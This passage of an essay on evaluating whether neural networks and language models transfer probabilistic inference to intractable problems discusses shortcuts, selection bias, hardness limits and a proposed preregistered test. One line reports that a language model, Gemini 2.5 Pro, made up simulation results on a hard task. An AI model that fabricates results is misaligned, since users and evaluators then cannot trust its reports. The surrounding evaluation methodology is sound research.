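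Such a shortcut can easily go unnoticed, as in the simpler problem of deciding which pairs of nodes in a graph are joined by a path. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs in which each pair of nodes had a link with probability 0.08. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of this type, but they almost never got every pair right on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two fully linked groups of ten. The fully linked groups should have been easy, because every connected pair has a direct link. More layers and an extensive search over training settings did not help.

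That measure is strict because it requires every pair in a graph to be right. A graph with 20 nodes has 400 ordered pairs, including each node paired with itself. If a model had a 99% chance of being right on each pair, independently of the others, it would get every pair right in only about 2% of graphs. The transformers may therefore have been right about most pairs. But they scored almost perfectly on the same measure for the type of graph they were trained on, so their procedure clearly depended on the type of graph.

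A larger model doesn't always fix this. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), models with wider internal representations approached 100% test accuracy on 100-node grids. On separate chains with the same number of nodes, the wider models fitted the training data but had a higher test loss. The researchers suggest that the models succeeded on grids by assigning each node a position in a low-dimensional space, a heuristic that suits grids. If so, their success on grids was not evidence that they had learned a general procedure.

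### Solvable problems as a selected sample

Even if a system has learned a general procedure, the problems that evaluators can solve exactly may not be representative of the ones users ask about, because the method used to compute the exact answers limits which problems can be included. The junction tree algorithm is practical only for networks with low treewidth, and QUICKSCORE is practical only for patients with few positive findings.

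This selection affects one of the successes on the medical network. Jaakkola and Jordan's approximation did well on the four cases with exact answers, which had 17 positive findings on average. It treated eight findings exactly, almost half of that average. Eight would be 22% of the findings in the median case, which had 36, and 13% in the largest, which had 61. Far fewer findings therefore had to be approximated in the cases that could be checked than in those that couldn't.

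A similar bias arises when the reference answers come from sampling. Evaluators often discard a problem if the sampler hasn't converged, and Cheng and colleagues point out that this removes the hardest instances. They kept all their problems and, in training, gave less weight to answers on which the sampler's separate runs disagreed. This avoids the selection bias, but the hardest problems still have the least reliable answers for training and testing.

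Cheng and colleagues also tried to prevent a model from passing merely because the test graphs resembled the training graphs. They describe training only on grids, trees and random graphs, and testing on different families. But in their results they label the fully connected models with 100 and 200 variables as part of the training range, although these belong to none of the three training families. It is therefore unclear how strictly they separated the training and test graphs.

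Harder problems may differ in their parameters as well as their size. The large medical network became easy for belief propagation when Murphy and colleagues changed only the disease priors. For amortised inference, *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that accuracy and stability decline when the process generating the data differs from the one used in training. Sometimes a network can't run on the new problem at all. In an example from *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a network trained on reaction times from an experiment with three conditions cannot take data from one with four.

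Language models add a further difficulty, because they can use a different method for each problem. In ProteinWorld, accuracy on the simple version did not indicate what a model would do when its method no longer applied. The models that calculated the simple posteriors almost exactly did so by working through a formula. The hard version had no formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of a simulation.

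### Whether the computation suffices

A general procedure can still be too slow. Trying every assignment works for any Boolean formula, but if it takes one second for 20 variables, it takes about 35,000 years for 60. A system with a fixed amount of computation per answer has to stop long before then or use a different method.

The hardness theorems imply that if one polynomial-time procedure came within a fixed error below 1/2 on every query to every Bayesian network, P would equal NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. A transformer that accepts inputs of any length runs in polynomial time, because its computation grows roughly with the square of the length, and this remains true if it writes out a polynomial number of reasoning steps. So unless P = NP, it must exceed any such error bound on some queries if they can be arbitrarily long.

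For a network of fixed size, the conclusion is weaker. If its input has a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible queries, and a large enough lookup table could answer them all. The theorems describe how computation grows with problem size, so they don't prove that a particular network fails on any particular 60-variable formula. Developers could train a larger network for each larger problem size. If these networks grew only polynomially with problem size and answered every query accurately, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lowest levels. This follows from a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980, and most complexity theorists consider this collapse very unlikely.

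Cheng and colleagues make no claim to have escaped these limits. They describe their network as a heuristic whose computation grows with the number of elimination steps. They also give a bound on how its errors add up. If each of T steps adds an error of at most ε, and each later step can multiply existing errors by up to M, the final error is at most

ε (1 + M + M² + … + M^(T−1)).

With ε = 0.0001 and M = 1, the bound is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 1,000. With M = 1.01, it is 0.017 after 100 steps but about 210 after 1,000, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 2. The actual error may be far below the bound, but a correct procedure with a small error per step can be reliable at one size and have no guarantee at ten times that size.

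The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that the queries people ask are hard, and a system can be useful without answering every query. Programs that solve Boolean formulas routinely handle practical ones with many thousands of variables, although the problem is NP-complete. The disagreement is therefore about which queries a system will face.

### Whether natural queries have helpful structure

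A defender of transfer can reply that real problems are much easier than the logic networks in the hardness proofs. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) makes a practical version of this point. The paper states that even crude approximation can be intractable, but it shows how to simplify an individual problem before solving it. The method uses a quantity from the running-time analysis of a sampling algorithm to find the parts of a network that cause the most difficulty, then splits the problem at those parts.

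Even when a network's structure allows efficient approximation, high accuracy can require a lot of computation. Dagum and Luby proved that, under certain conditions, inference can be approximated efficiently in networks without extreme probabilities. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) notes that the running time of their algorithm is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, and not in log(1/ε). If the time grows with 1/ε², each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the computation by 100. With an algorithm polynomial in log(1/ε), an extra digit adds comparatively little.

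Some networks transfer because their designers built in the right structure. In *It Just Takes Two* (2026), Wehenkel, Heinrich and colleagues trained an encoder on sets of at most two observations and used it on sets of thousands. The encoder summarises each observation separately and averages the summaries, so it can take a set of any size. The results matched or beat standard methods with far less computation.

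The last part of their system, which turns the average into a posterior, still needed further training on summaries combined in advance. The average alone is not enough because the posterior also depends on the number of observations. In a conjugate model with prior N(0, 1), noise variance 1 and observations averaging 1, the posterior mean is 0.667 after two observations and 0.999 after 1,000. A network can learn from small sets how to summarise data without learning how much weight to give the summary of a large set.

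To make this reply convincing, someone would have to measure the structure of the queries a system actually receives, such as their treewidth, the number of observations and how improbable the evidence is. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues similarly that in Bayesian models of moral decisions, any constraint that makes inference feasible must also be reasonable for the thing being modelled. Calling a problem "natural" is not enough, since medical experts built both ALARM and QMR-DT, but belief propagation worked on only one of them. The reply is also much weaker if an adversary chooses the queries, because they can look for ones that lack the helpful structure.

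### Following the error as difficulty rises

Evaluators can also measure the error at several levels of difficulty and extrapolate. This works only if the trend continues, and trends in this field can break suddenly. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained one network to handle several kinds of prior and likelihood, with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations. On simulated data, its 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time within the training range and 91% of the time in a test with up to 400 observations, but only 57% of the time in a test with up to 1,024. This drop could not have been predicted from the results up to 400. If the last test also included smaller datasets, the share at the largest sizes was probably even lower.

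In the models with random couplings, the posterior changes character at a critical coupling strength, which Cheng and colleagues place at about β = 1. Loopy belief propagation converged at β = 1 with 100 variables, but not at β = 1.5 with 200. Measurements on one side of a critical value are weak evidence about the other side, so a convincing extrapolation needs tests on both sides. Those tests should also increase each source of difficulty separately.

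Theory can give a better reason to extrapolate than a smooth curve can. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies networks that apply the same block repeatedly and can run for more rounds on harder problems. The task is again to determine which nodes of a graph are connected, and longer paths need more rounds. The paper proves that, under checkable conditions on the training graphs, a block trained on short paths also solves longer ones when it runs for more rounds. In the experiments, a model that solved one path length also solved every shorter length tested. But connectivity has an efficient exact algorithm, so the result covers problems that are harder than the training problems but still tractable. A comparable theorem for approximate posteriors would need to bound the error as the problem grows.

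### Looking for the procedure inside the network

Analysing a network's internals could address generality and continuity more directly. If researchers identified the procedure that produces the right answers on tractable queries, they could check whether the network also uses it on an intractable one, without needing the exact answer.

Agarwal and colleagues found that removing one attention head in the first layer of their elimination network did far more damage than removing any other. In Mamba, the recurrent network that did best in their comparison on hidden states, the final layer's activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. They also trained linear predictors to estimate the exact posterior's entropy from the transformer's activations, and found that the feedforward layers improved the predictions most.

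These findings show where the network holds some of the information, but not which procedure computes it. Any network that reports the right posterior must contain information about it, whether it runs the forward algorithm or uses a shortcut that works for 20 symbols. A stronger experiment would change the network's internal estimate of the current state and test whether all its later answers change as the forward algorithm requires. The researchers should also use the proposed procedure to predict where the network will start to fail, and test that prediction. For a large language model that can switch methods, they would need to repeat these tests on the harder queries.

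### More computation, or no answer

A system could run for longer on queries that are too hard for it. Ko and Domke tested this with importance sampling, which reweights many draws from the network's answer to bring them closer to the posterior. They measured error as a distance from long sampling runs. When only the number of observations exceeded the training range, reweighting cut the error from 0.027 to 0.0013, below the error of a much slower standard sampler. Reweighting helped less when only the number of unknowns exceeded the range. It cut the error from 0.031 to 0.024, twice the standard sampler's error, and made the estimated covariances worse.

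Importance sampling tends to need more draws as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose the exact posterior is a standard normal distribution in every dimension and the network's standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1. In 16 dimensions, about 19 weighted draws carry as much information as one exact draw. In 32 dimensions it takes about 370, and in 100 dimensions about 100 million. So extra computation is most useful when the network's approximation is already close to the exact posterior.

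The system could instead abstain, but then it would have to detect its own errors. Cheng and colleagues gave each answer a set of values meant to contain the true value at a chosen rate. On unfamiliar graphs, the sets contained the true value 81% of the time with a standard calibration method, and 90% with a version that gives more weight to calibration problems resembling the test problem. The weighted version depends on estimating that resemblance, which is impossible when no calibration problem is similar to the test problem.

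An abstention rule would be convincing if its developers fixed it in advance and it then caught nearly all the large errors on hard problems with known answers. Evaluators should also count how many accurate answers it withheld, because a system that refuses every difficult query makes no errors on them. Claims that extra computation improves accuracy should be tested similarly on hidden problems, to show that the error keeps falling with a practical amount of added computation. A system that only becomes more confident as it runs longer would fail this test.

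### Why a failure is more informative than a success

A claim of general accuracy covers both solvable and unsolvable cases, so one clear failure on a solvable case refutes it, but no number of successes on solvable cases can prove it. Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.2 to a system having a general procedure, which would certainly pass the test, and 0.8 to its having a shortcut. A failure would rule out the general procedure, but how much a pass would raise its probability depends on how likely the shortcut is to pass too.

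| Test | Probability that a shortcut passes | Probability of a general procedure after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On problems where the shortcut usually works | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0 |
| On problems chosen to break the shortcut | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0 |

Passing the easy test barely changes the evaluator's opinion of the system. More problems of the same kind may not help, because a shortcut that works on the first 1,000 will probably work on the next 1,000. Success is therefore evidence mainly about cases where the same shortcut would work.

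Failing a small problem refutes the claim that a system is accurate in general, but leaves open whether it is accurate on some other class of queries. Belief propagation, for example, fails on tiny networks with rare diseases, yet it decodes turbo codes that are far too large for exact inference. The evaluator must also check that the system caused the failure, and not an unstated prior, as may have happened in the swap task that Dalal and colleagues gave to language models.

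### A test that would bear on transfer

A good test would use one family of problems, raise the difficulty in steps, and withhold the hardest steps that can still be solved exactly from the system's developers. The developers would have to predict the system's error on those steps before the evaluators run them.

Networks of diseases and findings suit this design because the time needed for an exact answer roughly doubles with every positive finding, so evaluators can set the difficulty precisely, and because computers can now solve larger cases. In 1999, QUICKSCORE took 26.9 seconds on average for the four solvable cases, whose exact sums ranged from 1,024 terms to about a million, with a mean of about 525,000. A case with 36 positive findings, the median, needs 131,000 times as many terms as that mean and would have taken about 41 days. On hardware a thousand times faster, it would take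 about an hour. The program would also need high-precision arithmetic, which would take longer, because the terms alternate in sign and nearly cancel. Even so, many of the real cases that nobody could check in 1999 may now be solvable.

| Positive findings | Terms in the exact sum | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20, 25 | 1,024 to 34 million | Developers train and measure the error |
| 30, 35 | 1.1 billion and 34 billion | Hidden until the developers have registered a prediction |
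| 45 and above | 35 trillion or more | No exact answers at acceptable cost |

The test would then run as follows:

1. Evaluators publish the rules for generating networks and patients, together with problems and exact answers up to 25 findings.
2. The developers agree not to train or tune the system on larger problems. QUICKSCORE is public, so hiding the answers alone would not stop them from generating their own.
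3. The developers fix the system and its computation budget. They predict the average error at 30 and 35 findings and the share of problems with a large error, with a range for each.
4. The evaluators run the hidden problems and compare the results with the predictions.
5. They repeat the test with different disease priors, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while keeping the number of findings fixed.

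A separate control would swap the noisy-OR rule that makes QUICKSCORE possible for a different one, keeping the same graph and stating the new rule in the input. With only 20 diseases there are about a million combinations, so the evaluators can enumerate them whatever rule links diseases to findings. If the error rose sharply, the system had probably learned something specific to noisy-OR.

Suppose the average error is 0.004 nats at 10 findings and rises by half with every five additional findings, reaching 0.0135 nats at 25. This trend predicts errors of 0.020 at 30 and 0.030 at 35. If the errors measured on the hidden problems were 0.021 and 0.20, the trend would have broken inside the solvable range, and the evaluators would have no basis for extrapolating further. If they were 0.021 and 0.031, the evaluators would have some reason to expect about 0.07 at 45. But the same trend reaches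 0.23 nats at 60 findings, which may be too large for a medical decision, so a successful prediction can also be evidence that the system will become inaccurate on larger problems.

The studies compared here include parts of this design. Agarwal and colleagues tested sequences longer than those in training, but they registered no prediction and stopped at 50 symbols. The forward algorithm could have supplied exact answers for sequences of thousands of symbols. Filbry and colleagues can vary the number of classes and the dependencies between attributes in ProteinWorld, so they could move from the simple version to the hard one by adding one dependency at a time.

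Even a correct prediction supports only limited extrapolation. Success on held-out steps from 25 to 35 findings gives little support for extrapolating from 35 to 61, where the exact sum has 67 million times as many terms as at 35. Repeating the test on many different families would show how often such predictions hold and how far beyond the training range they usually fail.
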